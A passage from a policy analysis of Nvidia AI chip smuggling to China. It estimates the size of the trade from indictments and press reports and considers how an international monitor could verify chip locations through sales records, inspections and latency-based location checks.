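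A second figure comes from the Financial Times, which reported in July 2025 that smugglers had sent $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China in the three months after Trump tightened the controls. The report drew on sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the trade, and PC Gamer later mentioned the claim. At the same two server prices as before, $1 billion buys about 18,000 to 28,000 chips. That pace would mean 71,000 to 114,000 chips a year, somewhat under the think tank's median for 2024. The real number could be lower because buyers in China pay a large mark-up, which apparently came to nearly $290,000 a server in the Taiwan case.

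The Supermicro indictment suggests that the $1 billion figure was too low. It alleges $510 million in shipments from late April to mid-May 2025, within the same three months. If both figures are right and the $1 billion includes all of those shipments, a single customer accounted for about half of the smuggling in the period. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the newspaper's sources saw only part of the market.

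The same allegation makes the low end of the think tank's range hard to believe, at least for 2025, because around 9,000 chips in three weeks is nearly as many as the low end for a whole year.

If smugglers moved 140,000 chips a year in both 2024 and 2025, the prosecutors' figures of 21,000 to 26,000 would cover 8 or 9 per cent of the total, the narrow count 4 per cent, and the wide count about a third. If they moved 300,000 a year, even the wide count would cover only about 16 per cent. These shares are slightly too high because a few of the counted chips moved in 2023 or 2026.

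The best guess is that the charges filed so far cover around a tenth of the trade, but a quarter or a fortieth would not be very surprising. These counts include only chips that got through, so a chip's being covered in an indictment does not mean it was stopped.

Better data could narrow this estimate a good deal. If somebody identified a few hundred smuggled chips in Chinese data centres by serial number, prosecutors could check how many came from networks they had already charged. That proportion would give an estimate of those networks' share of all smuggled chips, provided the sample was reasonably random. Such a sample would be hard to get because the chips' owners are hiding them.

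### Nvidia's account of the scale

Nvidia has consistently described the problem as small. When the Houston case became public, a spokesperson told Axios (*DOJ*, 2025) that "millions of controlled GPUs are in service at businesses, homes, and schools" and that the company would work with the government to prevent "second-hand smuggling". Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, called reports of smuggling to China "fake news".

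The first of these statements is compatible with the estimates above. If Nvidia has millions of controlled chips in service, 140,000 a year is a few per cent of them, and a manufacturer could reasonably call that a marginal problem. For China, though, 140,000 chips a year is a serious supply. The Wire China noted that leading AI companies need hundreds of thousands of chips to train their models, and that the 7,000 or so in the Houston case were few by comparison.

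However, prosecutors allege that the hardware was sold new, not "second-hand", to buyers who lied. Hsu's baseboards came from Lenovo, and the servers in the New York and Taiwan cases came from Supermicro. Nvidia's own rules for large customers are supposed to catch such lies.

Huang's position may have changed. On 1 December 2026 he sat for a closed interview with members of the House of Representatives. Lawmakers said afterwards that he had admitted that smuggling takes place, according to International Business Times' *Jensen Huang Called China Chip Smuggling 'Fake News.'* (2026). *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's marathon House interview leaves lawmakers unconvinced* (Viviani, 2026) reports that he left without comment after about 12 hours. The lawmakers had been criticising him for weeks, so their summary needs some caution until there is a transcript. Even if it is accurate, the admission is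 little evidence of whether 10,000 or 300,000 chips are smuggled a year.

The day before the interview, Nvidia announced a new compliance officer who will report to Huang and the board. The company has not published a real estimate of how many diversions were missed, though it is better placed than anyone else to produce one because it knows how many chips it sold and to which manufacturers.

### Careless smugglers and large networks

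Investigators may mostly catch careless smugglers, which would bias any estimate based on prosecutions. English copied a company in China on an email about export compliance. Janford ordered GPUs under the name of a realtor, and someone in the Earthmade case told a Malaysian official in writing that the servers had gone to China. Analysts told The Wire China that the Houston scheme stood out for its brazenness. If these defendants are typical of those prosecuted, more careful smugglers are still operating, and prosecutors may have reached well under a tenth of the trade.

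Not every case fits this pattern. Earthmade's payments came from the same country as its declared shipments, so comparing the two would have raised no suspicion. The group in the Supermicro case allegedly had a board member's help and used false leases and thousands of dummy servers. Prosecutors still charged them, but rather late.

Whether a scheme is detected may depend more on where it operates than on how careful the smugglers are. All six American cases have at least one defendant who lived in the United States or worked with people there, and most of the goods passed through an American company or port. If a buyer in Malaysia orders servers built in Taiwan and sends them to Shenzhen without involving an American resident, there is no American export declaration and nobody for the FBI to arrest in the United States. Singapore and Taiwan have charged people in such schemes under their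 own laws, but Malaysia has not yet charged anyone. The missed diversions are therefore likely to be concentrated in the part of the trade that American prosecutors find hardest to reach.

There is a decent argument on the other side, which is that large smuggling operations are bad at keeping secrets. They need warehouse workers, drivers, accountants and somebody to print the labels. Suppose each participant has a 2 per cent chance per year of telling the authorities, independently of the others. (The 2 per cent is invented for the sake of the example.) For a group of $N$ people over $t$ years, the chance that at least one talks is:

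$$P = 1 - (1 - 0.02)^{Nt}$$

A group of four has a 15 per cent chance of being exposed within two years, while a group of thirty has a chance of about 70 per cent. If these odds are roughly right, most of the very large schemes should be detected within a few years, and those that remain hidden should mostly be small. The undetected schemes would then account for fewer chips than their number suggests.

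The Houston case supports this reading, since a labelling worker and an employee in Virginia both talked to agents. But people in these networks don't act independently, and the organisers can pay them, as allegedly happened with one of the Supermicro sales managers in Taiwan. Supermicro's compliance staff noticed the big customer in late 2024, but the shipments allegedly continued for months afterwards.

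A leak also helps only if it reaches someone who acts on it. BIS had the anonymous email about English for about two years before it obtained Kelly's phone, and the former officials say dozens of other leads went nowhere in 2025. On that evidence, someone in government may well already know about the large schemes, so it is more useful to ask how many investigators are free to work on them.

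## What an international monitor could obtain

The investigators in these cases worked for governments and could search a warehouse, keep a traveller's phone, order a bank to hand over statements and offer a suspect a lighter sentence. An international monitor, a body that several states appoint to check compliance with an agreement or with sanctions, normally has none of these powers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest that methods for enforcing American chip controls could later help monitor international agreements on AI. Whether that is realistic depends partly on how much of the evidence a monitor could collect by asking for it.

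### The UN panel on North Korea and its successor

The closest existing model is the UN panel of experts, a small group of specialists who investigate breaches of sanctions and report to the Security Council. The panel on North Korea worked from 2009 to 2024 and had eight members for most of that time. The resolution that created it only urged states and others to supply information, so anyone could ignore the panel's requests for it without penalty.

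Much of the panel's work was tracing equipment through its buyers. The panel would write to a manufacturer or its government with the markings on a piece of equipment and ask who had bought it, then write to that buyer, and so on. Such a trace ends at the first intermediary who doesn't reply. After South Korea recovered debris from a rocket that North Korea launched in December 2012, the panel traced parts to makers in several countries, including Britain, Switzerland and the United States.

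The panel could visit a site or examine goods only if the host state agreed. In 2013, Panama stopped and searched a North Korean freighter, found Cuban weapons under sacks of sugar, and seized the cargo. It then let the panel inspect what it had seized.

Some UN panels publish tables of the letters they sent and the answers they got. The North Korea panel has no well-established overall reply rate, and such a figure would be hard to interpret because a refusal counts as a reply.

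The panels also work to a lower standard of proof than a criminal court. In 2006 a Security Council working group recommended that they rely on authentic documents, corroborate what people tell them and give those they name a chance to respond. The UN's experts on the Democratic Republic of Congo have said they try to see things for themselves and otherwise look for at least three independent sources. But no defence lawyer cross-examines those sources, and the experts don't have to prove what anyone knew or intended, whereas American prosecutors have to prove wilfulness beyond reasonable doubt.

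States controlled the panel's reports as well as its access. The draft resolution to renew its mandate (UN Security Council, 2024) would have had the panel discuss its reports with the sanctions committee before submitting them to the Council. All 15 Council members sit on that committee, which decides by consensus. China held up publication of one report in 2011.

Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate on 28 March 2024. China abstained, the other 13 members voted in favour, and the mandate expired on 30 April, according to Security Council Report's *May 2024 Monthly Forecast* (2024). The panel had published its final report on 7 March. *UN Panel of Experts* (2024), published by 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, called the panel's loss a blow to people who study sanctions, because the panel's reports contained so much detail about evasion.

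Eleven states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team as a replacement in October 2024. In its first report, the team wrote that the veto had left the world "without an effective international mechanism" for monitoring. The team is voluntary, as 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) explains, and needs no Security Council vote. Its report on North Korean cyber operations and IT workers drew on submissions from member states, intelligence from private companies and open sources, according to 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025). Neither Russia nor China belongs to the team. North Korea calls the team's activities "illegal", Daily Maverick's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says* reported.

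### The evidence, kind by kind

The table assumes a monitor with about the same powers as the North Korea panel. Where prosecutors have not disclosed how they obtained an item, the third column lists the methods known from the other cases.

| Evidence | Who holds it | How investigators got it | How a monitor could get it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company registers | Government registries | Ordinary search | Openly, sometimes for a fee |
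| Court filings | Courts | Prosecutors and agents wrote many of them | Openly, once unsealed |
| Sales records with serial numbers | Nvidia, server makers, distributors | Requests and subpoenas | By request to the companies |
| End-user certificates | Suppliers and buyers | Suppliers' files | By request to the suppliers |
| Customs declarations | Customs agencies, freight companies | Government databases | By request to a state |
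| Bank transfers | Banks | Court orders and police powers | Through a state's compulsion |
| Private messages | The participants, sometimes cloud companies | Phone searches, cooperating participants | Through a state's compulsion, or from a participant |
| Site inspections | Site owners and host states | Visits by consent, searches, an undercover agent | By consent, or by right under a treaty |
| Seized hardware | Customs and police | Seizure | By request to the state that seized it |
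| Insiders | The people themselves | Tips, interviews, plea deals | Openly, if they come forward |

Registers and court filings cost almost nothing. The filings are surprisingly detailed, but they appear late, so a monitor that relied on them would learn of events long after they occurred. *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025) describes what happened at the Secaucus warehouse in May 2025, but the court received it on 28 November and sealed it. Singapore and Taiwan also publish much less than American courts do.

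Sales records are probably the most valuable records a monitor could obtain, because the trade starts with few companies. Nvidia sells directly to server makers, a handful of large distributors and some users. The chips become harder to trace once they reach the many small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald rate checks on export documents as low in effectiveness when used alone, since people can forge documents and hide behind shell companies. But an inspector needs to know which chips should be at a site, and the manufacturer's list of serial numbers is the best source for that.

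End-user certificates are in the same files. A company may be reluctant to share them because they could reveal its customers or its own mistakes. If the company shares them, the monitor can compare the end user's promise with what it finds on site, which is roughly how Singapore's prosecutors have built their case.

American export declarations are confidential, although BIS, the Census Bureau and customs officers can see them. Some countries sell shipping records, and the United States publishes many details of sea cargo, but servers usually travel by air. National trade statistics are public but too coarse to show one company's shipments, and mislabelled servers are counted in the wrong category. A monitor would therefore need help from customs agencies. These agencies share information with each other fairly routinely, and an agreement could more easily extend that practice to a monitor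 than give it access to criminal files.

Bank records are much harder to obtain because banks owe their customers confidentiality, and the police units that receive reports of suspicious payments share them with one another rather than with outsiders. A monitor would not have seen the $1 million payment from China to ALX unless the United States chose to disclose it.

The same goes for private messages, with one exception. The anonymous sender who gave BIS screenshots of English's emails could have sent them to a monitor instead. A monitor couldn't offer immunity or a lighter sentence, so it could not have obtained Sun's cooperation. But it could promise not to give the sender's name to any government, which might matter to an employee in Malaysia who trusts neither the local police nor the Americans.

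A monitor could trace seized servers fairly easily. Malaysian customs announced the seizure of 102 servers in 2026, and Taiwan stopped another 56. If both governments let the monitor read the serial numbers, Nvidia and the server makers could identify the first buyers. This would require both governments' consent and some company records, but no court order. Identifying the buyers would also show whether the Malaysian shipments came from networks that prosecutors already know about.

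### When one state asks another for evidence

Prosecutors can use mutual legal assistance to ask another state to question a witness, search a building or obtain bank records. The receiving state uses its own courts and police, so it can get evidence that a monitor would not get by letter.

A state asked for legal assistance can often refuse if the conduct would not be a crime under its own law. Lawyers call this requirement dual criminality, and states insist on it most often for searches and seizures. Singapore or Taiwan could therefore refuse a request that described a case only as a breach of American export controls.

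A monitor could not normally use the procedure, because the treaties are between states. A prosecutor who wanted to help could not freely pass on the results either, because the state that provides evidence commonly limits its use to the case in the request. The prosecutor would first have to ask that state for permission.

American grand jury secrecy is another obstacle, because prosecutors and grand jurors may not disclose what happens before a grand jury. A judge can let prosecutors give the material to a foreign court or prosecutor for a criminal investigation, but the federal rule has no similar exception for an international monitor. The rule does not bind witnesses, so Supermicro could give a monitor the same sales records it gives to prosecutors under subpoena. Its lawyers would probably advise against it while Liaw awaits trial.

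### Fraud on the supplier as common ground

Lying to a supplier looks like a better basis for cooperation than breaking an export rule, since most countries punish some form of fraud. Authorities applying dual criminality usually compare the conduct rather than the names of the offences. An American request about a buyer who signed a false end-user certificate would describe almost exactly the conduct that Singapore has charged people with.

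American fraud law also seems to fit. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that someone who uses a material lie to win a contract can be guilty of wire fraud even without intending to cause a financial loss. A smuggler who lied to a supplier could therefore be guilty even if he paid full price and the supplier lost nothing. American prosecutors have not needed this theory in the chip cases, but it would help them frame a request to Singapore.

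The offences don't match exactly across jurisdictions. For fraud, the lie must be material in the United States but not in Singapore, and Taiwan's prosecutors charged breach of trust and forgery instead of fraud. It is also harder to say who was deceived if the supplier's own managers took part in the scheme, as prosecutors allege in New York and Taiwan. The usual answer is that the managers deceived their employer, but Nvidia has reportedly told Taiwanese officials that it disagrees with the charges against its manager.

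Fraud is of limited use to a monitor because it depends on what the supplier asked. If a company sells servers without asking who will use them, it receives no false answer, and the servers can still end up in Shenzhen. Fraud on the supplier is a good reason for one state to help another, but a monitor of chip locations would need a rule about the chips themselves.

### Rebuilding the Supermicro case without warrants

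Suppose a monitor had received a tip in the summer of 2025 that Company-1 was sending Supermicro servers to China. Suppose also that the United States and Company-1's home state had agreed to cooperate with the monitor.

A monitor would have learned little from Supermicro's public accounts. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Company-1 was Supermicro's eleventh-largest customer in the 2024 financial year, with sales of $99.7 million, though ServerNews attributed that sum to the last quarter alone. Supermicro's revenue that year was about $15 billion, and American companies generally have to disclose dependence on a customer only if it provides at least 10 per cent of revenue.

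Old court records would have given the monitor reason to ask careful questions. In 2006 Supermicro pleaded guilty to illegally exporting goods to Iran through a distributor in Dubai. The case shows that the company had encountered this method before, though a case that old proves nothing about Company-1.

The monitor would then look up Company-1 in its home country's company register. The entry might list directors, shareholders and perhaps accounts. If Company-1 had little capital, it would have trouble explaining purchases of $2.5 billion. The monitor would also ask Supermicro for the serial numbers of everything it sold to Company-1. Supermicro's compliance staff had doubts about the customer and might have welcomed the request, but Liaw sat on the board and might have helped decide how to answer it.

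Taiwan's customs agency could confirm the deliveries to Company-1. A UN panel might struggle to request this confirmation because Taiwan is not a UN member. Any monitor of AI chips would need a separate arrangement with Taiwan, where most of them are made. Customs in Company-1's home state could look for large air shipments by the logistics company that repacked the servers. The unmarked boxes would not hide the servers' weight, which was roughly 190 tonnes for those that allegedly left in the spring of 2025.

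The monitor could also do a power check. The 2,107 units in the August 2025 audit were spread over three warehouses, according to Gerut. If all of them were eight-chip H100 servers, at about 10 kilowatts each, running them would take:

$$2{,}107 \times 10\ \text{kW} = 21{,}070\ \text{kW} \approx 21\ \text{MW}$$

About 2,100 H100 servers would need roughly 21 megawatts at full power, plus several megawatts for cooling. The same number of B200 servers, which draw about 14 kilowatts each, would need nearly 30 megawatts before cooling. The actual power supply at Company-1's sites is not public. If, for example, the leases it showed Supermicro were for a data centre with a 5-megawatt connection, that site could run at most 500 of the H100 servers at full power, leaving about 1,600 without power. Even the 18 megawatts that Speedmatrix leased in Malaysia would not have been enough to run all the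 servers at full power.

A low electricity bill is a reason to visit a site but not much more. Servers still in their boxes use no electricity, so Company-1 could have replied that it was still looking for space, and running servers often draw less than their maximum. The capacity of the site's electrical connection is better evidence because it limits how much power the site can draw. In this case, it would have cast doubt on the leases, which prosecutors say were false.

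The monitor might also have found an informant among the people who staged the dummy servers. According to the indictment, as quoted by Gerut, the staging required about 100 people, forklift operators, meals and a 20-person shuttle bus. Any one of those people could have told the monitor about it. The warehouse's owner could also have handed over the camera footage voluntarily.

With reasonable luck, the monitor could have reported by the end of 2025 that Supermicro had sold Company-1 thousands of servers, that most were missing, and that some of those on display were fakes. It would not have had Liaw's messages or known where in China the servers were, and it might not have been able to prove that they were in China. These findings would have fallen far short of a criminal case against Liaw. They would have been enough for Supermicro and Nvidia to stop selling to Company-1, but too late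 to stop the servers that left that spring.

### Making an inspection harder to fool

The reconstruction depends on an inspection that works better than the ones Company-1 received. Some of the improvements are quite simple:

- **Arrive at short notice.** Company-1 had time to relabel its dummies. Under an additional agreement that many states have signed, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can demand access to a place with 24 hours' notice, or two hours in some circumstances.
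- **Bring the manufacturer's list and switch servers on.** As in the Megaspeed census, a buyer's own inventory and a stack of boxes prove little.
- **Cover all the sites at once.** With three warehouses, a truck could move the same dummies from one to the next. Tamper-evident seals on units already counted would also help.
- **Read the identity from the chip.** Advanced Nvidia chips contain a cryptographic key that lets a chip prove which one it is. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using the stickers for a first screening and the key for confirmation.
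- **Check who is in the room.** They also recommend that the company submit the names and credentials of its representatives in advance. Sun allegedly introduced himself to the BIS officer as "Michael" from a law firm.
- **Send more than one inspector, at the monitor's expense.** Company-1 allegedly entertained Supermicro's auditor off site during the August count.

Inspectors would not have to switch on every server. If a fraction $f$ of the units are dummies and an inspector picks $n$ of them at random, the chance of missing every dummy is approximately:

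$$P = (1-f)^n$$

If half the units are dummies, ten tests would miss every dummy about once in a thousand visits. If one in ten is a dummy, it takes 44 tests to reduce the risk of missing them all to 1 per cent. Testing 44 servers is feasible but would take a long day, because they are heavy and a warehouse may not have suitable power. The inspector has to choose which units to test.

A cheaper method is to have owners send chips to the inspector. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or similar office. An international monitor could use its members' embassies. Data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45 per cent a year in one studied group of 1,056, so occasional requests would not disrupt them much. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective.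 That may be a little generous, because Shenzhen is only about four hours by air from Kuala Lumpur and a smuggler could try to fly a single chip back before the deadline, though doing so repeatedly, through customs, would be risky and expensive.

Video inspections reduce travel, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that AI can now generate a convincing live feed of a room that doesn't exist. They also note that the IAEA missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme in the 1980s partly because it concentrated on the sites Iraq had declared. A monitor who made a perfect count at Company-1's warehouses would likewise have learned nothing about an undeclared fourth building.

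### Checking a chip's location from afar

A chip that can prove its identity can also help to show where it is. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip of $t$ seconds limits the distance $d$ to the chip:

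$$d \le \frac{200{,}000 \times t}{2}\ \text{km}$$

A chip that responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a response from there would take at least 25 milliseconds.

The method is better at confirming an honest answer than at locating a smuggled chip. A slow reply could come from China or from a congested network in Malaysia. Real networks are also slower than the theoretical limit, and if an inspector allows for this, a cheat could use a fast private line to make a distant chip look closer. Somebody could also take over a landmark server. The check does not work during shipping or storage, when chips cannot reply and when much of the alleged diversion in these cases took place. Still, thousands of chips that never came online would be a good reason to send an inspector to Company-1.

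According to Avellar and Grunewald, developers have built a rudimentary version of location verification for the H100. Nvidia has confirmed that it is working on its own version, due first on the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is trivial for Nvidia. But Nvidia describes its data-centre management software, which would include the feature, as opt-in, so smugglers will not use it.

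Congress may make some kind of check compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require the Commerce Department to make sure that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism" for detecting diversion. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Liaw indictment became public. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, said that the Senate's annual defence bill would include it. In mid-November it was still only under consideration for the defence bill, and as of early December there was no report that it had become law.

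The Chip Security Act would not necessarily require electronic tracking of chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists periodic on-site audits, certifications by American companies that keep control of their chips, and location checks by landmark server as alternatives. The Commerce Department would choose among them. The version that the House committee approved would give the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

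The semiconductor industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, recalls Nvidia's representatives privately reacting with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nothing was in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation. Foster has an interest in the claim, but the H100 prototype makes it plausible.

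Nvidia has also objected to "backdoors", "kill switches" and "spyware" in its chips. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that the bill's text says it does not require any mechanism that hinders a chip's operation. This answers the objection to kill switches but only partly answers the security concern, because any new software that talks to an outside server gives attackers a target, and foreign customers may not trust an American company with their chips' locations.

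Another criticism is that the bill requires too little. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so an owner could move things before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the Supermicro allegations support the objection.

An international monitor would also be concerned about who operates the landmark servers. If Nvidia does, the monitor has to trust Nvidia's results. The monitor could run its own servers if Nvidia allowed the chips to respond to them, and about a dozen well-placed servers would cover much of Southeast Asia.

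### Relying on the states under inspection

A monitor with all these methods could still fail, because it would depend on the states it was supposed to check, as the North Korea panel did. In the panel's last month, three of its experts went to Ukraine, examined debris from a missile that had hit Kharkiv and identified it as North Korean. Russia, which had the most to lose from further work of this kind, had already used its veto to end the panel.

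Several governments would have reasons to obstruct a monitor. The United States might not want foreigners to read Nvidia's customer lists. Malaysia earns a great deal from data centres and for years did not ask who used them. China has little reason to help enforce controls aimed at it, and its law forbids people and companies there from giving evidence to foreign criminal investigators without official approval. Even Singapore and the United States, which are on friendly terms, have quarrelled over sharing information about Supermicro.

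An agreement could require companies to file information about AI chips at the time of sale, before anyone has a reason to withhold it. A monitor that has to ask for each document after something has gone wrong may be refused. If the monitor already held a register of every AI chip's serial number, buyer and declared location, a state that later stopped cooperating could not take those records back. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also recommends starting early, because chips already in use lack sophisticated location features. It recommends that governments track these chips now and have large computing companies report where their data centres are.

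The register would also make an owner's failure to respond more informative. The North Korea panel could do little when its letters went unanswered. With a register, an owner who had registered 1,000 chips in Johor and could not produce ten of them would have broken a specific obligation, and suppliers could stop deliveries without proof of where the chips had gone.

A monitor's survival also depends on the rules for ending its mandate. The North Korea panel needed a new resolution every year, so a single veto was enough to close it. The sanctions committee has no expiry date and still exists, although Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) noted that members had yet to appoint its chair for the year. A monitor with a permanent mandate would be harder to abolish, but its members could still withhold money or leave posts unfilled.

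A smaller group of states could go ahead without the others, as eleven states did over North Korea. This might work better for chips than for coal or oil, because Nvidia, TSMC and the main server makers are in a few places, chiefly the United States and Taiwan. Those two could supply most of the sales records, but they could not provide access to data centres in China. Unless China joined, the monitor could establish that servers were missing from Malaysia, but it would have no more right than BIS has to count them in Shenzhen.
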